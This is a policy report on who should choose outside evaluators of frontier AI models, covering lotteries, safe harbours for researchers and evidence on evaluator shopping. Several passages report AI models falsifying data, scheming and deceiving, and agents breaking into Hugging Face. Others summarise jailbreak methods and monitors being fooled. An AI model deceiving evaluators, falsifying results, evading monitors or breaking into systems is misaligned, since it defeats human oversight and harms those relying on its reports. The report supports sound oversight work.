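| Gujarat pollution audits | Plant, at a fixed cost | The regulator's software | Random draw | Adopted 2015 |
| Franken amendment | Issuer of the security | Board under the SEC | Lottery, rotation or a formula weighing past performance | Passed the Senate in 2010; never adopted |
| AI Assessment Fund, from Koivula and Tlaie | Developers, voluntarily | The fund | Eligibility rules, with rotation after a set period | Proposed 2025 |
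| Compulsory fund, from Kalkar and colleagues | Developers, by law | Allocation committee | Bids, then rotation or competition | Proposed 2026 |
| Article 92 of the EU AI Act | European Commission (inferred) | European Commission | Appointment of experts for a particular evaluation | In law |

### One assignment from list to publication

If a regulator combined Gujarat's draw and re-checks with the rules Kalkar and colleagues propose, an assignment might work as follows (the figures are illustrative). Suppose a developer tells the assigning body that it plans to release a model in eight weeks, and the law requires an outside test of the model's hacking ability.

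The body already has a list of six organisations approved for hacking tests. All six have passed security checks and signed a standard contract, so these steps don't use up testing time. Each now declares its investors, its business with the developer, and its staff's shareholdings and recent employers. One sells consulting services built on the developer's models, so the body removes it. Another has two employees who own shares in the developer, and it stays on the list on condition that those two employees take no part in the tests.

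The developer then has two working days to object. It documents that a third organisation recently had a data breach and has not fixed the cause, and the body accepts the objection. It also complains that a fourth is too harsh, which is not a valid ground. Another organisation has no team free, which leaves three, including the one the developer called too harsh.

Software draws one of the three evaluators at random, weighted by the number of teams each has available. If they have three teams, two teams and one team, their chances are 50%, 33% and 17%. The body publishes the names in the draw and the result, so that an official can't quietly draw again.

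The fee is the same whichever organisation wins. The body estimates that the work needs five people for five weeks, at $10,000 per person per week, and $150,000 of computing. It adds 10% to the $400,000 total and pays the resulting $440,000 from the pool. The evaluator has four weeks to run its tests, matching the 20 business days in the EU's code, and a fifth week to write its report. If the developer refuses a request from the evaluator, an independent arbitrator decides. If the developer still doesn't provide the information, the evaluator states in its report which conclusions it could not reach.

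A second team may then repeat a random sample of the tests on the same saved copy of the model. The evaluator doesn't know in advance whether this will happen. Gujarat re-checked 20% of readings, which was enough to catch most careless auditors because each of them took many readings. An AI evaluator might complete only four assignments a year, so re-checking a random 20% of assignments would give it a 59% chance of at least one re-check in a year. Re-checking half would raise that chance to 94%. The body would also have to link any accuracy bonus to a fixed margin of disagreement, because Gujarat's method of ranking auditors into quarters needs dozens of them, and there are too few AI evaluators for that.

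Finally, the developer has two weeks to correct factual errors and ask for secrets to be removed. It can add a reply to the report but can't stop publication. The developer and the licensing body receive the full report, while the public receives a statement of what the evaluator tested, what it found and what it could not assess. If there was a re-check, the statement also covers how far the two teams agreed. The whole process takes eight weeks, with one for the draw, five for the evaluation and two for comments.

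Developers have recently given outside evaluators between a few days and four weeks to test a model, so they would have to plan earlier. They could shorten the process by letting the evaluator prepare on an unfinished version, though the final tests would still have to use the version going on sale.

### If there are too few evaluators

A lottery needs several organisations able to do the work. If only two can test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and one has a conflict of interest, only the other can be appointed. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem because its generous fee attracted more auditors than it needed. A guaranteed fee might also attract AI evaluators over time, and the account for new entrants proposed by Kalkar and colleagues would help train them. But that would take years, and until then an assigning body would often have to appoint the only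 qualified evaluator available.

Even so, an evaluator appointed by a public body would know that the developer could not replace it after a critical report. This security may be the main benefit of assignment, and it doesn't require a large pool of evaluators. But a lottery can't correct a fault that every evaluator shares, such as the monoculture that Bogen and colleagues warned of.

The shortage also makes it harder to combine assigned and invited work. If a developer could later offer its assigned evaluator a paid project, the evaluator would again have a reason to please it. The assigning body would need to bar the evaluator from other work for that developer during the assignment and for a time afterwards. In a small field, this would leave fewer people for voluntary projects like the one METR is doing at Anthropic. That tradeoff seems reasonable for release decisions about dangerous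 capabilities, but probably not for every model update.

### Specialist skills and security

Developers can fairly object that a random draw might assign cybersecurity specialists to assess a biology risk. Drawing only from organisations approved for the particular test would prevent this. Kalkar and colleagues would instead have the committee choose by quality and rotate only among evaluators who are good enough. This is sensible when one organisation is clearly better than the others, but it gives the committee more discretion than a lottery would. An evaluator might then try to please the committee, as it might now try to please a developer.

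Assignments long enough for an evaluator to learn a developer's systems would still need a time limit. Koivula and Tlaie accept that long partnerships are efficient but would rotate evaluators, as British rules require for the auditors of listed companies. A fixed term of two or three years would prevent the developer from ending the assignment early and the evaluator from expecting to stay permanently.

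Rotation also creates a security risk, because each new evaluator increases the number of people who have seen a developer's confidential systems. Fixed terms of several years would expose those systems to fewer people than a new draw for every model. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the licensing body or a trusted contractor would check evaluators' buildings, computers and staff, and an evaluator that mishandled secrets could lose its licence and face legal action.

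### Political control of the assigner

Taking the choice away from developers gives someone else power over them. A government could assign friendly evaluators to companies it favoured and hostile ones to companies it disliked, or leave critical evaluators off the approved list. Developers and the public would both have good reason to fear this, because a lenient evaluator chosen by a government could be as misleading as one chosen by a company.

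A random draw gives the best protection at the moment of selection, which is why Gujarat's software leaves the regulator no discretion. But officials could still influence the result through the rules for joining the list. Kalkar and colleagues would have different bodies decide on qualifications, assignments and disputes, and would exclude companies and evaluators from governing the fund. Under their plan, a public body would approve the fund's budget even if the licensing body sat outside government. The fund would need income that neither politicians nor developers could cut off at short notice, which is one reason for a compulsory fee paid in advance.

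Article 92 offers less protection from political influence, because the Commission decides both when to investigate and whom to appoint. Requiring experts to be independent of AI providers does not make them independent of the Commission. That may be acceptable for occasional investigations, which a developer can challenge in the EU's courts. For routine tests before every release, choosing evaluators by public draw from a published list would make favouritism easier to detect.

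## The case for open application by any qualified researcher

Assigning evaluators at random would still leave the work to the few organisations on the approved list. Some researchers think the short list is itself the mistake. They would let any qualified researcher apply to test a model, and have someone other than the developer decide which applications to accept.

The best evidence for this view is the range of flaws that uninvited researchers have found. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites about 20 studies. Some researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards by writing requests in languages with little training text, and others removed a model's safeguards by retraining it through the company's own API. A developer's safety team and the few evaluators it invites may not include anyone who speaks those languages. When any qualified researcher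 can apply, a developer also can't avoid criticism by dropping one evaluator, and a second team can check the first team's findings.

### The safe harbour proposal

In 2024 the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies prohibited much of this research. A company could close the account of anyone who tried to bypass its model's safeguards, whatever the reason. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing its image generator for plagiarism. Longpre's team withholds most of the other cases to protect the researchers, and bases its wider account on informal conversations with colleagues, so it is hard to tell how common suspensions were.

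"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) proposes that companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. American companies could otherwise sue under laws against unauthorised computer access and against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. Researchers would have to respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. Anyone who followed the rules would have this protection without applying for it. It would not cover criminal charges, which a researcher might face for making an image generator produce illegal pictures.

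A company that has promised not to sue can still close a researcher's account, so Longpre and colleagues also propose a technical safe harbour. Universities, nonprofits or public bodies would review researchers, give them keys to the company's API, and be responsible for misuse of those they gave out. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its users' data. A company that did not want to share that much control could let researchers register their plans in advance and appeal suspensions, ideally to an independent reviewer and within about 30 days.

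In March 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting these ideas. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's argument that independent reviewers would "mitigate the concern of companies selecting their own evaluators". But Longpre and colleagues recognise that a company might work with only a few reviewing organisations or leave out its critics. They suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing and AI tools with researchers, help choose the reviewers.

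### What developers have adopted

OpenAI extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the new wording's scope was unclear. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the post announcing the letter, the Canadian developer Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its API if the tester disclosed the results, but made no explicit legal promise. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) said that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. That finding relied on the same review of seven companies as the original proposal, so it is weak evidence about changes after early 2024.

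Some of the researchers then addressed how flaws should be reported. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, proposes a standard report form and a central body that would send each report to every company affected, because a flaw in one model often exists in similar ones. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, supported the safe harbour idea. California's governor had requested the report. Two of its contributors, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, had also co-written the original safe harbour proposal, so the endorsement was not wholly independent.

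HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies, programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws. In January 2026 it published legal wording that its customers can choose to adopt to protect AI research, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). The protection covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. In March OpenAI launched a bounty for safety problems that are not conventional security flaws, such as hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent, as Infosecurity Magazine reported.

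Anthropic has kept more control over outside testing. One version of its security bounty policy excludes jailbreaks and gives the company "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, though Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows the policy. Anyone can email the company about a jailbreak, but its bounties for flaws in its models are private.

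None of these measures lets independent reviewers decide who gets access, which was the letter's second demand.

### Who decides in the developers' own schemes

Developers already accept applications from outside researchers for several kinds of work.

| Scheme | What an outsider does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Uses OpenAI's models for a research project, with free credits | OpenAI |
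| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | Uses Anthropic's models for a research project, with free credits | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | Searches for new risks and stress-tests systems | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Bio Bug Bounty | Tries to break the biology safeguards on a named model | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Reports a safety problem in an OpenAI product | OpenAI's own teams judge the reports |

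Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues reviewed the published terms of the two research programmes in December 2025 for *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Researchers had to reapply for further access, and neither company had public rules on what participants could publish. Longpre and colleagues had earlier found that companies often did not tell applicants they had been rejected, and reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. That impression came from the same informal conversations, but applicants who never hear back cannot check it.

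Developers do have difficulty judging evaluators they do not know. At an October 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that the number of outside evaluators was growing but that there was no clear framework for determining which were trustworthy and in what fields, according to Freedom to Tinker, a blog from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. An independent reviewer would face the same difficulty but would have less reason to favour applicants friendly to the developer when in doubt.

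OpenAI's biology bounty is an example of open application on a dangerous subject. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from April to June and offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would make the model answer all of the program's five biology questions. OpenAI later doubled the reward and added GPT-5.6, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty*. Participants attack the model with its safeguards on, so OpenAI doesn't have to give them a helpful-only version. But OpenAI still selects the participants, defines success and decides whether to pay for partial results.

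### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

European law already gives regulators, rather than companies, a similar decision in another field. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants a platform's internal data applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision.

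The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses who funds the work and can keep the data secure. The researcher must need the data to study a systemic risk, such as harm to elections or children, or the platform's measures against one, and must promise to publish the results free of charge. If the application passes, the regulator requires the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, because it doesn't have the data or because providing it would seriously endanger the service's security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator has 15 days to rule.

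Extending Article 40 to unreleased AI models would require a new law, because the article gives access to data, not to a product in development. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint experts to examine a model but gives researchers no right to apply. A new law would also have to limit the trade-secret objection, because an unreleased model is a trade secret and a developer could raise the objection to almost every request. The law could specify a minimum level of access that the developer must provide despite the objection, perhaps on the developer's premises.

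The timetable would need to change too. An objection and a ruling could take 30 days before testing began, longer than the four weeks METR had with GPT-5. A regulator could avoid this by approving researchers in advance and letting them start whenever a model was ready. The result would resemble licensing, except that individual academics could qualify without joining an evaluation company. Researchers would also have to delay publication until the model was on sale or the developer had fixed any flaw they had found. The regulator would need staff who could judge whether a proposed biology test was useful and whether the applicant could run it safely.

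### Who has the means to evaluate

Permission to test a model is of little use without the people, computing power and funding to do it. Adan and colleagues examined this problem in Africa in a study published in November 2026. They assessed 47 of more than 200 candidate sources in detail and selected 12 evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. Three researchers separately coded each project for who controlled its design and resources, the team's terms of access, the adequacy of the evaluation and the evaluators' independence, then settled their differences by discussion.

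In four projects, institutions outside Africa controlled the resources and all or most of the design, while African participants mainly contributed data, languages or test tasks. In five, African teams controlled the design but not the resources. Two of those five reviewed documents and ran no models. African teams controlled both the design and at least some of the resources in only three projects. No team that controlled only the design had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues caution that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

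The researchers also coded the roles of the ten members of an international network of government AI institutes in its three published joint tests, to see whether poverty alone explained the pattern. Singapore and the UK led parts of every test and ran models in all three, while the reports record no models run by Kenya or Canada. Canada is rich, so national income can't be the whole explanation, though Canada may have chosen its role. Kenya went from checking answers in Kiswahili in the second test to writing ten new tasks on fraud and phishing in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform. Automated scoring in the third test was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no institute from India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, took part.

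Anyone can download the parameters of two of the models in the second exercise. Kenya didn't need a developer's permission to test them, so a safe harbour would not have changed its role. A researcher with the same shortage of equipment or staff would gain little from a right to apply, and universities that already have both would probably fill most of the places. Adan and colleagues want access to last several years, and each participant in a joint test to lead part of it and use the models directly.

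But useful work doesn't have to be expensive. A South African university team built and tested a collection of more than 115,000 social media posts in five languages with no outside funding, using its own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. The team was highly independent on the study's scale. Such a team might benefit a good deal from legal protection and stable access to commercial models. The study covers African projects and the network's members, so it can't show how common such teams are in Asia or Latin America.

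### Which models could be open to applicants

Longpre and colleagues limit their proposal to models already available to the public. An additional researcher using such a model with its safeguards on adds little risk, and the work doesn't have to be finished before a launch. A successful jailbreak can still be dangerous, which is a good reason for the 90-day confidentiality period and for some selection of researchers in biology.

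The developers' security argument is strongest for access to helpful-only models and to the parameters of unreleased models. An academic post and a sound research plan are not enough to settle that concern. The number of people with this kind of access has to stay small, whoever chooses them.

Open application also can't ensure that anyone tests for a particular danger, because researchers choose their own subjects. A hundred applicants might study political bias while none studies biological weapons. Even a serious finding would come after the developer had decided to release the model. The developer could still strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it could not recall published parameters, so models released that way most need testing beforehand.

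Some applicants could still take part in pre-deployment testing. A developer could reserve places for researchers chosen by an outside reviewer and give them API access to the version it planned to sell, with the safeguards on. Researchers who speak Kiswahili or Telugu might then find failures before the public did. A vetted evaluator would still have to test the helpful-only version.

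## Whether developers pick evaluators for favourable findings

Licensing, independent assignment and open application all respond to a suspicion that developers who are free to choose their evaluators will engage in evaluator shopping, which means choosing, keeping or dropping evaluators according to how favourable their findings are likely to be. Economists have looked for similar behaviour among companies that hire financial auditors and banks that hire credit rating agencies, and have often found it. There is much less evidence about AI, partly because the relevant records are private.

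### Four ways to shop

Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers largely control the terms of an assessment. A developer could use this control to seek favourable findings in four ways. It could choose an evaluator with a reputation for leniency, or one without the skill to find much. It could drop an evaluator after a strict report. It could narrow the scope or shorten the time until even a strict evaluator had little to report. Or it could commission several reports and publish only the good ones.

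Even an honest, strict evaluator can produce a clean report if the developer narrows the work. Apollo Research saw GPT-6 Astra falsify data 17 times in 10,000 runs. With time for only 100 runs, and the same rate of falsification, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing none. A developer might cut the testing time to get that result, or because its release date was close. The report would look the same in both cases, so a single short testing window is weak evidence of motive.

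### What the freedom to choose is worth

Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of three evaluators has an independent 60% chance of raising a concern about it. If someone else assigns one of them, the developer has a 40% chance of getting a clean report. If the developer can commission all three and publish only the most favourable report, that chance rises to about 78%, because all three would raise a concern only about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

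All three evaluators in this example are honest and equally strict. The developer benefits from chance, because it can keep commissioning reports until an evaluator misses the flaw. If it commissions them one at a time and stops at the first clean one, it will pay for about two on average instead of three.

A clean report should reassure readers less if the developer could have picked it from several. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 40% chance of clearing a flawed model and a 20% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound one, and a reader initially thinks the model is as likely to be flawed as sound. After a clean report from an assigned evaluator, the reader should put the chance that the model is sound at 67%. If the developer published the best of three reports, the chance is only 56%. A reader who doesn't know about the other two reports will be more confident than the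 evidence justifies.

The table shows how the chance of a clean report on the flawed model changes with the circumstances.

| How the developer gets its report | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|
| Someone else assigns one evaluator | 40% |
| Best of three, with independent judgments | 78% |
| Best of three, with a correlation of 0.5 between judgments | 59% |
| Best of three, with a correlation of 0.8 | 48% |
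| Three reports, all of which the developer must publish | 6% chance that all three are clean |
| Developer picks the most lenient of three evaluators with different standards | 70% |

Correlated judgments reduce the gain because a second opinion is less likely to differ from the first. The table assumes that evaluators sometimes all reach the same verdict, perhaps because they run the same tests, and otherwise judge independently. With a correlation of 0.5, they reach the same verdict for a shared reason half the time, which gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 78%, or 59%. But evaluators who think alike also miss the same flaws, so a second evaluator adds little even when the developer is honest.

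Compulsory disclosure also removes the gain. A developer that had to publish every report would have an entirely clean record only 6% of the time if it commissioned three, compared with 40% if it commissioned one, the same chance as with an assigned evaluator. But the rule would discourage the usually good practice of inviting several evaluators. A law could avoid this by requiring at least two or three reports from every large developer, so that none could look better by commissioning fewer.

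Disclosure does not solve the problem if a developer knows in advance which evaluators are lenient. In the last row of the table, the three evaluators would raise a concern with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is still 0.6, so an evaluator drawn at random would give a clean report 40% of the time. A developer that picks the most lenient evaluator would get a clean report 70% of the time, and a public list of its engagements would show one evaluator and one published report. Detecting this would require a record of how each evaluator's past findings compared with other evaluators' findings on the same models.

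The example also assumes that the model stays the same between reports. Developers often fix what an evaluator finds and test again, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explained for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. If one evaluator finds a flaw, the developer fixes it, and a second evaluator finds nothing, the second report may be accurate. But outsiders who see only that report cannot tell whether the developer fixed a flaw or looked for a more favourable evaluator.

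### What theories of credit rating predict

Economists have studied shopping most closely in credit rating, where banks pay agencies to grade the bonds they sell. Skreta and Veldkamp showed in 2009 that shopping can inflate published ratings even when every agency reports truthfully, as in the worked example. The more the agencies' judgments vary by chance, the more a bank can gain by collecting several and showing investors the best. This is discouraging for AI, because evaluators use different methods, and their results can depend heavily on how skilfully they draw out a model's abilities. Tests for misalignment are probably the easiest to shop for, since there is the least agreement on how to run them.

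*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro 2010, published in the Journal of Finance in 2012) also allows the agencies to be dishonest. In its model, each agency posts a fee and privately receives an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good or bad. It then proposes a rating to the issuer, which pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand these incentives, while others take ratings at face value. An agency can earn a fee by calling a bad investment good, but it loses reputation if the investment later defaults.

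In the model, a single agency often serves the market better than two. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives issuers another chance to get a good rating, and under a wide range of assumptions the second effect is larger. Ratings are more inflated when investors are more trusting, when failures are less likely to expose the agency, and when the issuer is a large or repeat customer.

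Bolton and colleagues use the model to examine a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the three main agencies, under which issuers had to pay upfront whatever the rating. In the model, this stops agencies from inflating ratings, because they no longer lose the fee by being strict. It doesn't stop shopping, because issuers can still hide ratings they dislike. To prevent that, a regulator must require issuers to disclose every rating they have sought. Bolton and colleagues concede that disclosure addresses only explicit shopping, not the implicit kind, in which an issuer anticipates the rating an agency would give.

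Parts of the model fit AI poorly. OpenAI offers compensation to every evaluator, and several evaluators take no money from developers, so a developer can't usually withhold a fee by declining to publish. Evaluators also face a weaker threat to their reputations than rating agencies do. A default shows clearly that a top rating was wrong, but it may take years to discover that an evaluator missed a dangerous ability, if anyone ever does. The conclusion about upfront payment still applies to AI, because it depends only on the developer's power to keep reports private. A flat fee, which the researchers' open letter of September would allow, leaves a developer as free to shop for favourable findings as before.

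The result about competition matters for proposals to expand the field. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Almost everyone who writes about AI evaluation wants more, for good reasons. But if developers can commission evaluators privately and choose what to publish, each new evaluator also gives them another chance to get a favourable report.

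### Evidence from company audits

An auditor who doubts a company's accounts or its ability to stay in business can say so in the annual audit opinion. Such an opinion can lower the company's share price and make borrowing harder, so managers have a reason to replace an auditor who is likely to issue one.

Early American studies compared the last opinion from a company's old auditor with the first from its new one. Opinions did not generally improve after a switch, and the researchers concluded that shopping for better opinions was futile. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, thought this comparison was flawed and used a different method to study British companies. A company in growing trouble might get a bad opinion from its new auditor and still have improved its chances by switching, if its old auditor would have been even more likely to give one.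 The right comparison is between the opinion a company received and the one it would have received had it made the opposite decision about switching auditors.

Lennox estimated this from data on companies that changed auditors and companies that kept them. He first predicted how likely each company was to get an unfavourable opinion from its existing auditor and from a new one, using its profits, debts, size, previous opinion and similar facts. He then found that British companies were more likely to switch when the predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion was lower with a new auditor.

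*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the method to American companies between 1996 and 1998. The sample contained 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals. Just under 7% of the audit opinions were unfavourable, and most of these warned that the company might not survive. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals, or about 140 cases, which is less than 1% of all the decisions in the sample.

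American companies did this despite rules that should have made it harder. They had to report a change of auditor promptly to the SEC, along with any disagreements or unfavourable opinions from the previous two years, and the outgoing auditor had to notify the SEC separately. Britain had no equivalent requirement to notify its stock exchange. The American rules may still have reduced shopping.

Companies that were shopping for favourable opinions also tended to dismiss their auditors later in the year than other companies. Lennox suggests that they may have been waiting to learn what the old auditor would say, looking longer for a compliant replacement, or leaving the new auditor less time to find problems. A frontier developer that replaced an evaluator shortly before a release would also leave the new one less time to find problems, whatever its reasons for the change.

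Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's auditing, were more likely to disapprove of dismissals that the model attributed to shopping. The companies dismissed the auditors anyway, and afterwards independent members were more likely to leave the committee. Some may have resigned in protest, and managers may have removed others. Some proposals would have a board committee oversee an AI developer's choice of evaluators. If that committee could only object, it might have little effect, so it would need the power to block the choice or to report its objection publicly.

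Other researchers have found shopping in some settings and not in others. According to the American Accounting Association, a study of many financially distressed American companies found that most had shopped for opinions and that it worked. Shopping was probably much more common there because troubled companies have more to gain from a favourable opinion. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain shopped successfully by changing audit firms but not by changing the partner in charge within a firm, although earlier research had found that companies in China did both. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* examines auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls and finds shopping mainly where audit firms compete strongly, which agrees with the prediction that more choice can mean more shopping.

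All these studies infer a motive from a statistical pattern. Something the researchers couldn't observe, such as a breakdown in working relations, might make an auditor both stricter and more likely to lose the client. The strongest reason to believe the findings is that the pattern appears in several countries and periods.

### Evidence from credit ratings

Credit rating provides a clearer test of whether it matters who pays. Investors paid for ratings until Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers, but rose to match Moody's once S&P charged issuers too.

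Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a change in the economy or in the bonds themselves can't easily explain the result. A general revision of S&P's standards can't easily explain it either, because S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, because the expected fees were larger or the bond was of lower quality. However, the study by Jiang and colleagues shows that payment influenced the rating, not that issuers played one agency off against the other, so it supports pooled funding more directly than independent assignment.

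An issuer that shops for ratings avoids strict agencies. GlobalCapital's *Moody's Warns Investors On Rating Shoppers* describes a likely example with a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a security that pays investors from a pool of loans or bonds. Moody's had rated the first nine CDOs from an issuer called C-BASS, but not the tenth. Moody's suggested that bankers were leaving it out of some deals because it took a more conservative view of the risk from changing interest rates. The issuer's manager could not comment in time, so the motive remains Moody's inference. Investors could see that a rating was missing because every earlier deal had carried one.

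Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, asked whether shopping was the main cause of inflated CDO ratings. Banks divided each CDO into slices called tranches, and the safest received the top rating, AAA. Tranches that both Moody's and S&P had rated AAA defaulted more often than those with only one AAA rating, even though investors had paid more for them. If issuers were shopping, the tranches with one AAA rating should have been riskier, because the other agency had perhaps refused to give them the same rating.

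The study's alternative explanation is catering, in which an agency relaxes its judgment to keep up with a more generous rival. It found that agencies raised their ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. However, other research on CDOs found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, as expected if issuers were shopping for ratings, so both practices probably occurred.

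Publishing every rating that an issuer sought would reveal shopping but not catering, because catered ratings would all agree. Similarly, publishing every report on an AI model wouldn't reveal that two evaluators had written favourable ones because they wanted to be invited back. Readers would take the second report as confirmation of the first.

### What is known about AI developers

The clearest evidence of selective publication in AI concerns a popularity ranking rather than safety evaluation. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

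Publishing only the best of many scores raises the result even when the models are equally good. If 27 equally good versions had normally distributed scores, the best would be expected to score about two standard deviations above their true level. Meta's versions presumably differed, and developers ordinarily choose the best version of a product, so some of the gain would be real. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and the leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

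The episode shows that AI companies, given the chance, will test privately and publish selectively when a ranking helps them sell a product. It doesn't show that they do the same with evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A private Arena test costs a company little and takes no negotiation, while a safety evaluation involves a contract, security checks and outside staff who know the results. Those staff might speak up if the developer hid a serious result, although their contracts may forbid it.

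The accounts cited here include several cases in which a developer invited an evaluator back after an unwelcome finding, and none in which a frontier developer demonstrably dropped an evaluator because of a harsh report.

| Evaluator and developer | Unwelcome finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and Anthropic | Advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often (2025) | Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, in less than a week |
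| UK AISI and OpenAI | Found one method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied (2026) | UK AISI tested Astra before release |
| METR and Anthropic | Disabled or fooled some of Anthropic's internal monitors with modest effort (March 2026) | Anthropic admitted a METR team of six in October |
| METR and OpenAI | Investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (summer 2026) | OpenAI invited METR to examine a training run in November, with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |

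Anthropic published Apollo's advice in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which counts against the idea that developers hide all harsh criticism. But the advice concerned an early version, and Anthropic released a later one after further training. OpenAI published the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, but in the system card for Astra, a newer model that looked better by comparison. The best test would be whether a company publishes an unfavourable finding about the version it is about to sell. The closest case is the finding that safeguards on GPT-5.5 had failed, which OpenAI published while saying it had fixed the problem.

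These cases show that a harsh report doesn't always end a relationship, but not how often it does, because the evaluators who return are also the ones the public hears about. If a developer stopped working with a small firm after a harsh report covered by a confidentiality agreement, the public wouldn't find out. OpenAI could replace all four of the firms it did not name in the Astra system card by the next release without any reader noticing. METR, Apollo and UK AISI are also unusually hard to drop quietly, since journalists and researchers would ask why. UK AISI is further protected because it is part of a government.

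An evaluator's absence can also wrongly suggest that a developer excluded it. METR lists no evaluation report produced with Anthropic on one of its models between those on Claude 3.7 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but during that time METR tested Anthropic's monitors and reviewed one of its risk reports. Apollo's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was missing because Apollo needed more time. OpenAI did not include METR among the evaluators it named for Astra, a week or so after METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but invited it back in November. None of the accounts explains METR's absence from the Astra list.

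The evidence that developers choose lenient evaluators is weaker still. Anthropic's choice of Accenture, which sells services built on Claude, is the obvious case to worry about, but a commercial tie doesn't show that an evaluator is lenient. No one has published a comparison of how often different evaluators raise concerns about the same model, and evaluators mostly test for different things.

There is good evidence that developers limit evaluators' scope and time, but not that they do so to get better results. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received only four days, according to its disclosure, which NPR quotes. The disclosure also notes that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, says independent evaluations often need at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told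 NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

The known testing periods show no pattern of shrinking after harsh reports and staying long for friendly evaluators, as they should if developers were punishing strict evaluators with less time. All evaluators get little time, including those with no record of criticism, which suggests that release schedules are the main cause. Evaluators accept this because their bargaining position is weak. But the public still gets a report that lists fewer problems than a longer test would have found, and a developer that benefits from this has little reason to change the schedule.

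### The records that would reveal shopping

In 2008 Brian Clarkson, the president of Moody's rating business, acknowledged that there was a lot of rating shopping. He said the market didn't know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals" (quoted by Bolton and colleagues). Similarly, readers of an AI developer's system card can see which evaluators contributed, but not which ones the developer approached, which began work, or which delivered a report that the company did not share. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that public information rarely shows whether negative findings were "softened or withheld".

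A register of engagements would fill much of this gap. It would need to record when the developer and evaluator first made contact, the scope and time the evaluator asked for, what it received, and whether it delivered findings. AEF-1 disclosures already provide some of this. Outsiders know only from SecureBio's disclosure that it received less time than OpenAI had agreed to. But these disclosures are voluntary and come only from evaluators whose work has become public.

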